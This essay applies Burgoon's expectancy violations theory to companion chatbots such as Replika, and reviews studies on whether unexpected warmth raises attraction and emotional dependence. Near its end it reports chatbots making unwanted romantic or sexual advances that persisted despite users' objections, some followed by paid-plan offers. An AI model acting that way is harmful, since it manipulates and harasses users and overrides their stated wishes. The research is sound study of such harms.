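# Unexpected warmth from companion chatbots: expectancy violations, attraction and emotional dependence

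## Expectancy violations theory and the claim about chatbots

Expectancy violations theory is about how people react when others behave unexpectedly. Judee Burgoon, a communication scholar at the University of Arizona, began work on it in the 1970s, at first to explain what happens when people stand closer together or farther apart than usual. Its best-known prediction is that someone who violates an expectation in a pleasant way can be liked more than someone who is equally pleasant but behaves as expected.

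The prediction can be applied to companion chatbots, which are conversational AI systems that people use, or firms offer, mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika is a well-known example. A persona chatbot speaks as a named character with a personality and often a life story, and many products are both companion and persona chatbots.

In a hypothetical case, a woman who has used a companion chatbot for a week asks it to help her write to her landlord about a broken boiler. The chatbot drafts the message, then asks about her sister's operation, which she had mentioned in passing a few days before, and says it has been thinking about her all day. She had expected a competent paragraph about the boiler. The reply is closer to what a good friend might send, and she is pleased.

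Did the surprise make the chatbot more attractive to her than the kind words alone would have? And could an attraction that began this way grow into emotional dependence, so that she feels distress without the chatbot or neglects other things for it? Burgoon's theory gives a reason to think that surprise has some effect of its own. But the theory is based on experiments with people who met face to face, and even among people, the evidence for the effects of pleasant surprises is weaker than for unpleasant ones.

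### From personal space to a general theory

In the 1960s, the anthropologist Edward Hall sorted American conversations by distance, from under 18 inches for intimates to 12 feet and beyond for public occasions. He advised people to learn the distances of the culture they were in and keep to them. According to Em Griffin's textbook chapter *Expectancy Violations Theory*, Burgoon agreed that people have definite expectations about how close others should come, but she thought that breaking them was sometimes "a superior strategy to conformity".

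By the mid-1980s Burgoon had decided that studying distance alone made little sense, and she extended the model to facial expression, eye contact, touch and body lean. She later applied it to what people say as well, in marriages and between cultures, and dropped the word "nonverbal" from the theory's name. Without that last extension, the theory would hardly apply to a chatbot that communicates only in text.

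The theory starts from an expectancy, which in Burgoon's usage is what a person predicts another will do, as distinct from what the person wants or thinks proper. The everyday word "expect" can mean any of the three. Floyd and Voloudakis (1999), in *Affectionate Behavior in Adult Platonic Friendships*, note that employees may expect a pay rise because it comes every year or because granting it would be the right thing for management to do, and either reason can apply without the other. The woman with the boiler may well have wanted some affection from her chatbot, but she did not predict it, which is what matters for the theory.

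Griffin traces people's predictions of how someone will behave to three sources. The first is context, which covers cultural norms and the setting of the conversation; a classroom calls for more distance than a private chat in an office. The second is the relationship, including the two people's similarity, familiarity, liking for each other and relative status. The third is the communicator's own characteristics, such as age, sex, background, looks, personality and style of talking. All three apply fairly easily to chatbots. People will predict different behaviour from an app sold as a companion than from a bank's help desk, and after a week of brisk exchanges with a chatbot they will expect more of the same. They will also expect reserve from a persona that its makers describe as shy.

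### What a broken expectation sets off

People disregard small departures from what they expect. A larger one draws their attention away from the topic and towards the person responsible. They try to work out what the act means, and then judge whether they like it. Burgoon calls the result the violation valence, which is how good or bad the unexpected act itself seems, whoever does it. A violation is positive if the recipient judges it favourably and negative if they judge it unfavourably.

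Some acts, such as a deliberate poke in the eye, have an obvious meaning. Others are ambiguous. Touch is the standard example, since an unexpected hand on the arm might express interest in the conversation, affection, dominance or a sexual advance. According to the theory, people interpret an ambiguous act by considering who did it. They assess the other party's communicator reward valence, Burgoon's term for how rewarding that party seems overall, including the power to reward or punish later. Status, ability and good looks raise it, and so does talk that conveys liking, appreciation and trust. The same touch seems friendly from someone with a high reward valence but not from someone with a low one.

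So the communicator's identity matters most when the act is ambiguous. When people broadly agree on what an act means, Burgoon expects it to have similar effects whether a rewarding or an unrewarding person performs it. Griffin adds that, other things being equal, the act matters more than the actor, though a very strong feeling about the actor can override this. For example, an unexpected handshake from someone repellent may still produce a shudder.

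Griffin describes four students who each approached him with a request during one class break. He expected students to stand between two and a half and six feet away, and none of them did. Andre, who was brilliant, asked for a scholarship endorsement from less than a foot away. Dawn, who had announced that he was her favourite teacher, invited him to lunch from across the room. He said yes to both. Belinda, whose comments in class were very sarcastic, asked for help with a paper from two feet away, and Charlie, who seldom came to class, proposed water polo from seven feet. He turned both down. Distance does not explain his answers, since the nearest and the furthest student both succeeded, but reward valence is consistent with all four. The story is still weak evidence, because Griffin knew his answers before he applied the current theory to them, and because a simpler rule, that people say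 yes to those they like, fits just as well without involving surprise.

A chatbot's warmth may be more ambiguous than a person's because text lacks nonverbal cues. Burgoon has found that few nonverbal acts stay ambiguous once other signals surround them. For example, nearly everyone takes a touch on the arm as a sign of involvement in the conversation when it comes with a forward lean, a direct gaze and an animated face. If a chatbot writes that it has been thinking about the user all day, she could take this as a courtesy, a device to keep her subscribed or, if she is so inclined, something like care. If the message really is that ambiguous, the theory implies that her general view of the chatbot will decide how she interprets it. That view may be quite favourable, since the chatbot is patient, useful and always available. It is a separate question whether a chatbot that shares no past with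 her and has nothing at risk can be rewarding in the way a friend is.

### The predicted order of outcomes

Behaviour that matches the forecast is a confirmation, and confirmations can also be pleasant or unpleasant. Together, the two distinctions give four cases, which the theory ranks.

| Predicted rank | Case | What the user predicted | What the user got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Positive violation | A businesslike reply | A warm reply |
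| 2 | Positive confirmation | A warm reply | A warm reply |
| 3 | Negative confirmation | A cold reply | A cold reply |
| 4 (worst) | Negative violation | A warm reply | A cold reply |

The order follows from the principle that surprise strengthens a judgement, whether favourable or unfavourable. *Is what's unexpected undesirable?* (2026), which applies the theory to men and women who act against gender stereotypes, describes evaluations as becoming more extreme in the direction of the deviation. The theory can therefore explain rewards for unexpected behaviour as well as penalties.

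Nobody needs a theory to predict that people prefer warm replies to cold ones. What is distinctive is the gap between ranks 1 and 2, where the same warm reply arrives and only the forecast differs. A little notation helps here. Write A(w, e) for the attraction a person feels towards a speaker who shows warmth w when the person had predicted warmth e. The theory's distinctive prediction is then

A(high, low) > A(high, high).

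An experimenter who instructs a speaker to be warmer than usual is instead comparing A(high, normal) with A(normal, normal). If attraction goes up, surprise may be the reason, or people may just like warmth. To separate these explanations, an experiment must vary the warmth people predict independently of the warmth they receive.

Researchers in this tradition also commonly distinguish social attraction, which is wanting someone as a friend, from task attraction, which is wanting someone as a partner for getting things done. A typical item for measuring social attraction is "I think this person could be a good friend of mine." For task attraction, people rate their confidence in the other person's ability to get a job done. The woman's chatbot might become more attractive to her in either sense, but social attraction is the one that matters for a worry about companionship and dependence.

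### What Burgoon gave up

The early model contained a "threat threshold", a boundary around the body that would provoke fight or flight if a stranger crossed it. The idea sounded right, but repeated experiments failed to find the threshold, so Burgoon dropped it. Griffin notes that his own case contradicted it too, because Andre stood well inside the supposed boundary and still got his endorsement. By Griffin's count, the early model explained only one of his four answers.

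Burgoon gradually reduced the role of arousal in the theory. She first held that a violation aroused people physically and that this arousal drove everything afterwards. She later softened the idea to an "orienting response", a kind of mental alertness that turns attention to the violator. The physical evidence for even this weaker version was mixed. Le Poire and Burgoon (1996), in *Usefulness of differentiating arousal responses within communication theories*, had people talk to a partner whose involvement in the conversation suddenly rose or fell, and recorded heart rate, skin temperature and pulse volume every five seconds. Heart rate rose after every kind of change, whereas an orienting response should slow it. They suspected that their measurements were too coarse, so they ran a second study with only the largest changes and took readings every half second. This time heart rate fell,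 as predicted. Burgoon now treats arousal as a side effect of violations, no longer as a necessary link between the surprise and the change in attraction.

Expectancy violations theory requires only that an affectionate message catch the user's attention and prompt a judgement about its meaning and its sender. This makes the theory easier to apply to chatbots, because researchers don't have to show that the message makes the user's heart beat faster.

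Burgoon also came to see the theory as too one-sided, because it did not fully account for how often people in conversation respond in kind. With her former students Lesa Stern and Leesa Dillman, she extended it into interaction adaptation theory, in which a person enters a conversation with a blend of requirements (what they need), expectations (what they predict) and desires (what they would like). If the other's behaviour is better than this blend, the person moves towards it, and if it is worse, the person pulls away or tries to compensate. Griffin describes a student whose casual friend unexpectedly began playing with her hair one evening. The student found that she liked it, and the two became closer friends. A lonely chatbot user could be in a similar position, needing company and wanting affection but expecting boilerplate.

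The surviving theory's record is respectable but not strong. Griffin, who admires the theory, concedes that almost every test Burgoon runs seems to yield mixed results, though he suggests that its predictions may now be more reliable than a long-range weather forecast. He also cites a 1998 comparison of three theories of how people respond to closeness, touch and gaze. None was right all the time, but Burgoon's did better than the other two.

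### How pleasant surprises fare among people

A fair amount of evidence supports the theory. Floyd and Voloudakis list more than a dozen earlier experiments, on distance, gaze, touch, involvement and pleasantness, as support for the claim that a rewarding person gains more from a positive violation than from normal behaviour. Griffin describes a 1992 experiment by Burgoon in which people working on a problem almost always welcomed an unexpected touch, regardless of the toucher's status, gender or looks. He also reports her study of married people, who said how much intimate talk they expected from their partner and how much they got. Those who got about what they expected were moderately satisfied, and those who got more were highly satisfied. The marriage result seems to fit the theory's prediction, but it is open to the objection above, since the highly satisfied spouses may have been responding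 to the amount of intimate talk rather than to the fact that it exceeded their expectations.

The experiments closest to unexpected affection are less encouraging. The teaching summary *Nonverbal Behaviors and Social Rewards* describes one that Burgoon and Jerold Hale published in 1988. The researchers had pairs of friends talk with each other and with strangers. One member of each pair secretly worked for the experimenters and showed one of three levels of immediacy, meaning behaviour that signals closeness and involvement. Some behaved normally, some moved further away and acted unreceptive, and some moved closer and seemed more involved than usual. Their partners then rated them on credibility, attraction and what their behaviour seemed to convey about the relationship.

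Burgoon and Hale had predicted that extra closeness would raise the ratings of friends and lower those of strangers. Coldness lowered the ratings of both, but extra closeness did not significantly raise or lower either. The result for strangers is of some interest because a chatbot in its first week is more like a stranger than a friend. But the lack of a gain for friends is a problem for the theory, which should work best when a friend is a little warmer than usual.

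Floyd and Voloudakis looked at affection directly. They recruited 40 pairs of platonic friends, 40 men and 40 women with an average age of about 20, and filmed each pair in two conversations of about four minutes on subjects such as what they really liked about their relationship. Between the conversations, they took one friend aside and asked them to change how they behaved in the second. In 20 pairs, this friend was to show much more closeness, liking and appreciation, and in the other 20 to become distant and cold. The other friend did not know about the request. The experimenters prescribed no particular behaviour, and the friends asked to be warmer chose to sit closer, lean in, gesture more and touch their friend on the shoulder or forearm.

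Coldness changed people's ratings, all on a scale from 1 to 7, much more than extra affection did. Friends who received extra affection raised their rating of the other's behaviour from 5.56 to 5.89. Friends who met coldness lowered theirs from 5.71 to 4.48, a change almost four times as large. The experimenters also examined seven more specific impressions, such as how similar, receptive or composed the other person seemed. Coldness reliably worsened all seven, while extra affection reliably improved only the other's perceived character, from 6.19 to 6.38.

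Attraction was not among them. The theory requires it to rise in the warm pairs and fall in the cold ones, and the analysis of social and task attraction did not show that pattern. Nor did people answer warmth with warmth, as the theory predicts they will with someone rewarding. Trained observers scored the recipients' smiling, nodding and laughter at 4.14 in the first conversation and 4.09 in the warmer second one. (The cameras failed for seven pairs, and the observers gave only one overall score per conversation, so they could have missed a brief response.)

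Floyd and Voloudakis attribute the small effect of the extra affection to a ceiling effect, an idea they take from earlier work by Burgoon and colleagues. People already regard affection between friends as good, and these friendships scored about 6 out of 7 for how rewarding they were, which left little room for improvement. The instructed friends' own reports fit this explanation. Those in the warm group rated their affection at 5.90 before the instruction and 6.59 after it, whereas those in the cold group went from 5.88 to 3.48. In the observers' scores, however, immediacy rose by 1.7 points in the warm group and fell by 1.5 in the cold group. The uninstructed friends therefore reacted to the decrease but barely registered an increase of about the same size.

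It is also doubtful that the warm behaviour surprised recipients much. Those in the warm group rated how expected it was at an average of 5.46 for the first conversation. For the second, the paper reports 5.09 in one place and 5.55 in another. The extra affection was slightly unexpected if the lower figure is correct, and not unexpected at all if the higher one is. Several of the items behind that score also mix what people predict with what they consider appropriate, such as whether the partner "acted in an appropriate manner", so a friend's welcome but unusual affection could still score as expected. The experiment is therefore more a weak test of the theory than a refutation of it.

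The study is also limited as evidence about chatbots because few if any of the friends in the warm group put their affection into words, and a text chatbot has only words. Floyd and Voloudakis wondered whether people would respond differently to written affection, such as in an e-mail. A user who expects a piece of software also starts with a much lower opinion of it than she would have of a close friend, so an affectionate message has more room to raise that opinion.

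Neither of these experiments compares A(high, low) with A(high, high). Two others come closer because the experimenters manipulated what people expected. In *Effects of Communication Expectancies, Actual Communication, and Expectancy Disconfirmation*, Burgoon and Le Poire (1993) led participants to expect good or bad things of a partner, who then behaved either pleasantly or unpleasantly while the two worked on a problem. Behaviour that contradicted expectations changed participants' evaluations relative to behaviour that confirmed them, as the theory requires. The effect was clearest for partners whom participants held in high regard. But the expectations also had an effect of their own, since participants who had expected bad things, especially of the partner's personal qualities, still judged the partner differently after they had met. Low expectations may therefore both make warmth stand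 out and lead people to discount it.

The best human evidence that surprise has an effect of its own comes from Le Poire and Yoshimura (1999), *The effects of expectancies and actual communication on nonverbal adaptation*. In a fully crossed design, participants expected a pleasant or an unpleasant partner, then met one who was highly involved in the conversation or hardly involved at all. Those who had expected an unpleasant partner and met a highly involved one reported a stronger desire to interact again than any other group, including those who had expected a pleasant partner and met one.

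This is the order the theory predicts, on a measure close to social attraction. But the partner's behavior itself strongly predicted people's emotions and evaluations, so surprise intensified an existing effect. These participants had also expected someone unpleasant. Chatbot users more often expect blandness, so warmth departs less from their expectations.

### The claim in four premises

A chatbot's warmth here means the friendliness, care and interest in the user that its messages express. Unexpected intimacy can take the form of self-disclosure, which means telling another person personal things about oneself. Chatbots produce statements of this kind, whether or not there is any inner life behind them. The claim that pleasant surprises from chatbots can lead to emotional dependence can be divided into four premises.

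1. The warmth exceeds what the user expected.
2. The user judges the excess favourably.
3. The excess raises attraction beyond what the same warmth would do if the user had expected it.
4. The raised attraction grows into emotional dependence, a continued need for the chatbot to manage feelings, with distress at its loss or neglect of other things for it.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Someone who downloads an app because its advertisements promise a loving partner has already predicted warmth, so receiving it is a positive confirmation, however delightful, and premise 1 fails. Another user may be surprised when the chatbot says it has been thinking of her all day, but find the message creepy. In that case premise 2 fails, and the theory predicts a loss of attraction. To test premise 1 properly, a researcher has to ask users what they predict before the warm message arrives,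 because they may misremember their predictions afterward.

Premise 3 is the only one specific to Burgoon's theory, and the human evidence for it is suggestive at best. Burgoon and colleagues have applied the theory to machines, with uneven results. In the pilot study in *The Role of Expectations in Human-Computer Interaction* (Bonito, Burgoon and Bengtsson, 1999), human-like features did not raise people's evaluations of a computer partner. In *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory* (Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues, 2016), however, pleasant surprises raised the task attraction of "embodied agents".

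Even if premise 3 is false, warm chatbots could still be harmful, because users might become attached through warmth alone. Whether surprise also contributes matters in practice. Suppose a firm tells new users plainly how affectionate its chatbot will be. If surprise contributes to attachment, the notice should weaken the effect of the first affectionate messages. If warmth alone causes attachment, the notice should make no difference, and anyone worried about dependence would have to look at the warmth itself.

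The theory doesn't cover premise 4. Burgoon and her students study attraction, credibility, persuasion and involvement, and the experiments with friends and strangers measured these outcomes within a single session. Dependence takes longer to develop, and over that time premises 3 and 4 are in tension. People base their expectations partly on experience, so a user who receives affectionate messages from a chatbot every evening learns to predict them. By the second or third week, the same message has dropped from rank 1 to rank 2. Surprise could help explain why the woman with the boiler came back the next day, but it is much less able to explain why she might still be coming back six months later, unless the warmth keeps escalating or arrives too irregularly to predict. Otherwise, something else has to sustain the attachment, such as habit or a drive to return that persists even after the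 conversations have stopped giving much pleasure.

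## Whether users expect less warmth than they get

Premise 1, that the chatbot is warmer than the user expected, can be true of one user and false of another user of the same product, because their expectations may differ.

### Where users' forecasts come from

Most people had ideas about machines long before they talked to one. The communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for a mental shortcut in which people who know they are dealing with a machine assume that it is precise, impartial and bound by rules, and often that it is cold. The shortcut lowers the warmth people expect but raises some of their other expectations. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,894 people what they thought it would be like to share a recent emotional experience with an AI chatbot and with a human listener. On average, participants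 expected more emotional support from the human but expected the chatbot to be less judgemental and better at keeping a confidence.

Firms that sell companion chatbots encourage customers to expect warmth. Replika's app store listing promised to make users feel heard "because it genuinely cares about you", a line that De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) quote in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Customers who even partly believe this will expect plenty of warmth before their first chat. Calling the product a "companion" rather than an "assistant" also matters, because it suggests affection rather than help.

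Other users' stories also set expectations. In the interviews for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), most participants said their AI romances began with curiosity, prompted by the technology itself or by seeing other people with AI on social media. People who have seen someone introduce an AI partner know that a chatbot can be that warm, though they may doubt that it would happen to them.

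After a while, direct experience probably outweighs all of these. The woman with the broken boiler was using a companion product, so warmth could only have surprised her if a week of brisk exchanges had changed the expectations set by the advertising.

### Three kinds of user

People who install a companion app to be loved are the least likely to be surprised by its warmth. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), summarising earlier research, lists loneliness, isolation and dissatisfaction with human relationships among the main reasons people turn to AI companions. People with these reasons want warmth but may not expect much of it. Still, few would install the app if they expected none.

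People who use a general assistant for work probably start with very different expectations from people who use a companion chatbot. For *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 103 heavy users of Replika and 101 heavy users of ChatGPT, and asked them to rank 16 roles that the chatbot might fill. Replika users gave "friend" an average rank of 4.0. ChatGPT users gave it 9.8, far below "assistant" at 2.8, and put "partner" almost last. The researchers also interviewed 15 people from each group. Fourteen of the Replika users mainly wanted companionship, and 13 of the ChatGPT users mainly wanted to get things done. Participants had already used the chatbots heavily for at least a month, so their answers are only an indirect guide to what they expected at the start.

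About a third of the ChatGPT interviewees had nevertheless found some emotional support in it. One man of 23 had moved to a new city, felt isolated and began to confide in ChatGPT as he might in a counsellor. Another had started with medical questions about his son's chronic illness and ended up using it as a confidant. Premise 1 fits people like these best, because they came for information and had little reason to predict tenderness. (Many other ChatGPT users resisted any emotional engagement, some because they were afraid of becoming dependent.)

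People who use persona chatbots for entertainment fall somewhere in between. What they expect depends largely on the persona. They expect flirtation from a flirtatious vampire, whereas affection from a gruff detective would be out of character. They may also treat any affection as part of the story, aimed at the role they are playing. If so, they are most likely to be surprised when the character seems to leave the plot and take an interest in the user's own life. This is mostly reasoning from the theory, since there is little direct evidence about what these users expect.

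The survey by Manoli and colleagues also suggests that people can become strongly attached to a chatbot whose affection they expected. On a scale from 0 to 10, Replika users rated their love for the chatbot at 6.6 on average, and ChatGPT users rated theirs at 2.4. Replika users had more reason to expect warmth because they had chosen a product built for it. That choice also means the comparison can't show what their expectations contributed.

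### Relationships that nobody planned

The best-known evidence about accidental attachment comes from *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts in MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members at the time. In 10.2% of posts, the writer described a relationship that had begun unintentionally, most often through practical tasks (6.6%) and less often through entertainment (1.8%) or curiosity (1.5%). In 6.5%, the writer had deliberately looked for a companion. The chatbots were mostly general-purpose ones, with 36.7% of posts mentioning a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika.

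The abstract's claim that AI companionship emerges "unintentionally through functional use rather than deliberate seeking" is too strong. In more than four-fifths of the posts the writer gave no origin, and about six in ten of those who gave one called it unintended. A language model sorted the posts, and a second model that repeated the work agreed with it only moderately. Replika users also have their own Reddit forum, which would make general assistants look more dominant in these posts than they are. Members have a reason to stress that they never went looking for an AI partner, because saying so answers the charge that they were desperate. Pataranutaporn and colleagues themselves interpret the many stories of "organic" beginnings partly as a way for members to present themselves as rational.

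Survey evidence, as well as evidence from Reddit, supports the link with general assistants. In the survey for *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), 73% of respondents who saw their AI as a confidant, friend, romantic partner or family member used a general-purpose system, and 26% used a roleplay one.

A relationship can be unplanned without its warmth being unexpected. One member of the Reddit community opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, began adding cute emoji, thanks and terms of endearment, and later gave the chatbot a name. If the chatbot replied in kind, the user had little reason to be surprised, having been affectionate first. Another member wrote of a connection that "developed slowly, over time" through creative projects and conversation. When warmth grows that gradually, the user can come to expect more of it, so no single message has to violate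 their expectations.

Some people do describe a sudden change from neutral to warm. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in relationships with AI companions, most of whom had started by using the chatbot for work or for creative tasks such as writing and role-play. None had set out to start a romance with an AI model, and two described the early exchanges as neutral or "politely, assistant-like". Four of the 13 recalled a moment when the chatbot suddenly called them "wife" or "husband", or called itself their boyfriend, and interviewees saw such moments as the start of the relationship. A participant in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* had a milder experience. They had been "just getting information" when ChatGPT "started being completely different with me" and produced more emotional messages.

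These people welcomed behaviour very different from what one expects of an office tool. But Lee and colleagues looked for people who already had an AI companion, so somebody who stopped using ChatGPT when it called her its wife would not have been in the sample. Their interviews therefore support premise 1 for some users of assistants, but don't show how often such users judge the surprise favourably.

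Researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University asked about expectations more directly, in interviews with 26 adults presented at a conference in July 2025. They looked in AI communities on the Chinese platforms Weibo, Xiaohongshu and Douban for people who had talked with AI and typically felt anxious about socialising. Most of the interviewees saw chatbots as objective, unbiased and rational, much as Sundar's heuristic would suggest. Some had told their chatbots to criticise them, to guard against bias. Interviewees were pleased when a chatbot turned out to be warm and empathetic, and the researchers conclude that pleasant surprises satisfied users more than met expectations did.

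This is the order that Burgoon's theory predicts, but the interviews didn't test that order. They are a rare case of researchers applying her distinction to chatbot users' own accounts. The interviewees were looking back, and someone who has grown fond of a chatbot may remember its early kindness as more surprising than it was. The surprises and the met expectations also involved different behaviour. A user who asked for criticism and was surprised to get tenderness, for example, may simply have preferred tenderness to the criticism that another user asked for and got. Socially anxious people may value an accepting listener more than most. Some interviewees also avoided forming expectations and saw no need to keep reminding themselves that they were talking to a machine, particularly when they wanted comfort. They may have had no clear expectation to violate.

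### Forecasts set against experience

Researchers can avoid relying on people's memory of what they expected by asking them beforehand, as the communication researchers Lew and Walther did in a pilot survey about chatbots. The design is stronger if researchers ask the same people again after the conversation.

De Freitas and colleagues compared expected and actual loneliness in April 2023. They told participants what they would be doing for 15 minutes and asked how lonely and how connected they expected to feel afterwards, then asked how they felt when the 15 minutes were over. The maximum score was 100, and higher scores meant participants felt lonelier and less connected.

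| What people did for 15 minutes | Forecast | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chatted with an AI companion | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Chatted with a chatbot they took for a person | 37.7 | 25.6 |
| Chatted with a person | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| Used YouTube | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Did nothing | 61.2 | 63.7 |

As premise 1 would suggest, people who talked to the AI companion felt better than they had predicted, by about nine points. People who talked to a person predicted their feelings roughly correctly.

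However, people underestimated how much YouTube would help by almost as much, and unexpected warmth is unlikely to be the reason. The largest error came from people who believed throughout that they were talking to a person, so low expectations of machines can't explain it. The researchers excluded the 63% of this group who saw through the deception, which probably left those who had an unusually good conversation. The groups were also small, with only 54 people talking to the declared AI. All of these figures concern how people would feel, whereas premise 1 concerns how the chatbot would behave, and someone could predict the chatbot's kindness accurately but still underestimate how much it would help.

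The forecasts suggest that a label can affect what people expect. Before reading any messages, people who thought they were about to meet another person predicted scores of 36 to 38, while those who knew they would meet an AI predicted almost 44.

A year later the gap had almost disappeared. In a week-long experiment in April 2024, De Freitas and colleagues had 314 people talk to a caring, friendly chatbot for 15 minutes a day, while a separate group of 246 imagined doing so and predicted the effect. The second group predicted that each session would reduce loneliness by 4.4 points, and the sessions actually reduced it by 5.9 on average. The difference is statistically significant when all seven days are pooled, but not when the analysis accounts for repeated answers from the same person, nor on any single day. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's popularity had raised people's expectations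 of chatbots. If so, premise 1 is becoming less true as people become familiar with the technology.

Shi and colleagues still found a large gap in two experiments with more recent models, and their questions come closer to measuring warmth. Participants rated how much emotional support they would expect from an AI and from a human. They then had a five-minute text conversation about an emotional experience with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 or another participant, and rated the support they had received. Both the chatbots and the human listeners had instructions to be supportive and empathetic. Ratings of the AI's support rose by 1.07 points, more than the 0.79-point lead that people had given humans beforehand. Ratings of human support did not rise, so answering the same questions twice doesn't by itself explain the increase. Even people who had wanted to talk to an AI received more support than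 they had predicted.

This is the best evidence for premise 1, although it comes from strangers in an experiment rather than regular companion users. But the same experiments also give reason for caution about premise 3, the claim that surprise adds to attraction. Among the people who talked to an AI, those who had asked for one found it more empathic and enjoyed the conversation more than those who had asked for a human. They had also expected more support from the AI. When the researchers used a language model to score the AI's replies, the scores showed no difference in empathy between the two groups. If surprise were all that mattered, the people who had asked for a human should have been more impressed, because they expected less. They may have been disappointed not to get the partner they wanted, or they may have discounted kindness from a source they thought little of.

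### How expectations catch up

Shi and colleagues also found that five minutes with an AI changed how people who had asked for a human rated its support. Their ratings rose to the level that people who favored the AI had predicted at the outset. If people base their next forecast on their last conversation, much of the surprise could be gone by the second session.

A simple model shows what happens even if people learn more slowly. Suppose that after each session a user's forecast moves a fixed fraction r of the way towards the warmth they have just received. If the warmth stays the same and the initial gap is G, the gap after n sessions is

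G × (1 − r)ⁿ.

In an invented example, a chatbot's warmth is always 80 on a 100-point scale. The user first predicts 40, and each session closes 30% of the remaining gap between the user's prediction and the actual warmth.

| Sessions so far | Predicted warmth | Actual warmth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 | 52 | 80 | 28 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 5 | 73 | 80 | 7 |
| 10 | 79 | 80 | 1 |

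Half of the surprise is gone after two sessions. After five, the gap is about 7 points, and after ten it is about 1. Burgoon holds that people disregard small departures from what they expect, so the warmth would stop registering as a violation well before the gap reached zero. The numbers are arbitrary, but a different learning rate would change only how long the surprise at steady warmth takes to fade.

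Warmth can stay pleasant once users expect it. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the daily drop in loneliness was largest on the first day and roughly level for the other six. Surprise may have added to the first day's drop, while ordinary company accounted for the rest of the benefit. The first day's drop might equally have been larger because everything about the study was new.

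A chatbot could in principle keep exceeding the user's forecast by becoming steadily warmer, but only until it reached the top of the scale. To hold the gap in the example at 40 points, its warmth would have to rise by 12 points after every session, which would take it past the top by the third session. A gap of 10 points would need a rise of only 3 points a session and could last about a week of daily use. New versions of a product might renew the surprise, especially as newer models show more relationship-seeking behaviour (behaviour that invites a bond, such as simulated emotion and signs of personal investment). The novelty of any one version would probably wear off, though, and chatbots do seem to lose some of their appeal over four weeks of use.

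Could varied warmth do better? Suppose the chatbot's warmth is 60 in half of its sessions and 100 in the other half, in no particular order. The user learns to predict about 80, and from then on every session is a surprise of 20 points. But half of those surprises are unpleasant, and the friends in Floyd and Voloudakis's experiment reacted far more strongly to coldness than to extra affection. This chatbot might well end up less attractive than one that was reliably at 80. (Whether it would also be easier to give up is another matter.)

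Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, found some evidence that changes in tone matter as well as its level. People's happiness after short chatbot conversations varied with "prediction errors", the differences between the expected and actual emotional tone. But the researchers measured the tone of what participants wrote, not the chatbot's warmth, and they inferred participants' expectations instead of asking about them. The error with the largest effect was in each participant's opening message, before the chatbot had written anything.

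A more promising approach would be to vary the form of the warmth rather than the amount. The woman with the boiler may come to predict that her chatbot will be kind, without predicting that it will ask about her sister's operation. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* quotes a user who says that an AI they had created often gives them "little surprises" and romantic gifts. Some people build in the uncertainty themselves. A member of MyBoyfriendIsAI described a document in which the companion would draw random numbers for her mood, her health, how well she had slept and what she had been reading, so that each conversation began a little differently. These users have come to expect surprises, but they still can't predict what the next one will be.

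It is unclear how many users want unexpected warmth. When Manoli and colleagues interviewed Replika users, one said that a human partner was for excitement and unpredictability and an AI partner was for stability. Another, whose disability kept her mostly at home, valued Replika because it probably wouldn't reject her or walk away. People like them value a companion because they can predict its affection.

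## Unwelcome intimacy and withdrawn warmth

The woman with the broken boiler was pleased to read that her chatbot had been thinking about her all day. If the next message had been "I love you," she would hardly have expected it after a week of brisk exchanges, so premise 1 would easily hold. Premise 2, that the user judges the extra warmth favourably, is much less certain. In Burgoon's theory, the unexpected message ranks highest of all cases if she likes it and lowest if she doesn't.

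### How people interpret "I love you"

A user could take a chatbot's unexpected tenderness as care, either because she thinks the chatbot has feelings or because she enjoys tenderness wherever it comes from. She may see it as manipulation if a subscription offer appears right afterwards. It would look like a malfunction in the middle of a paragraph about heating engineers. It will probably feel like harassment if she has already told the chatbot to stop flirting.

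The same message can mean different things depending on the circumstances. Consent probably matters most, because a user may have invited romantic messages or ruled them out. The role the user chose is a kind of standing consent. Replika sells subscribers a choice of relationship that includes friend, partner, spouse, sibling and mentor, and someone who picks "sibling" wants familial affection rather than romance. Timing matters too, since "I missed you" makes sense after a month of daily conversation but not after six messages. Sexual content is harder to interpret as harmless, so by Burgoon's reasoning a favourable view of the sender should do less to make it welcome.

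A message can be wrong because of the recipient's age, even if the recipient welcomes it. A 13-year-old who is flattered by a chatbot's advances has experienced a positive expectancy violation in Burgoon's sense, but the advances are still unacceptable and may be more dangerous than ones the child finds disgusting.

### Complaints about Replika

The largest collection of cases in which intimacy repelled people comes from app reviews. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, gathered 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, written between 2017 and October 2023. They discarded very short and very long reviews and used software to keep only the negative ones, which left 35,105. They then used a language model to pick out 1,040 that seemed to complain of unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. Human annotators read these, rejected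 240 as false alarms and analysed the remaining 800.

| What the reviewer complained about | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot persisted despite objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| It sent or requested unwanted photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| It made romantic or sexual overtures, then the app offered a paid plan | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings, downvotes or "stop" commands failed | 85 | 10.6% |
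| The advances came very early | 79 | 9.9% |
| Role-play became uncomfortable | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

(Some reviews fall into more than one row.)

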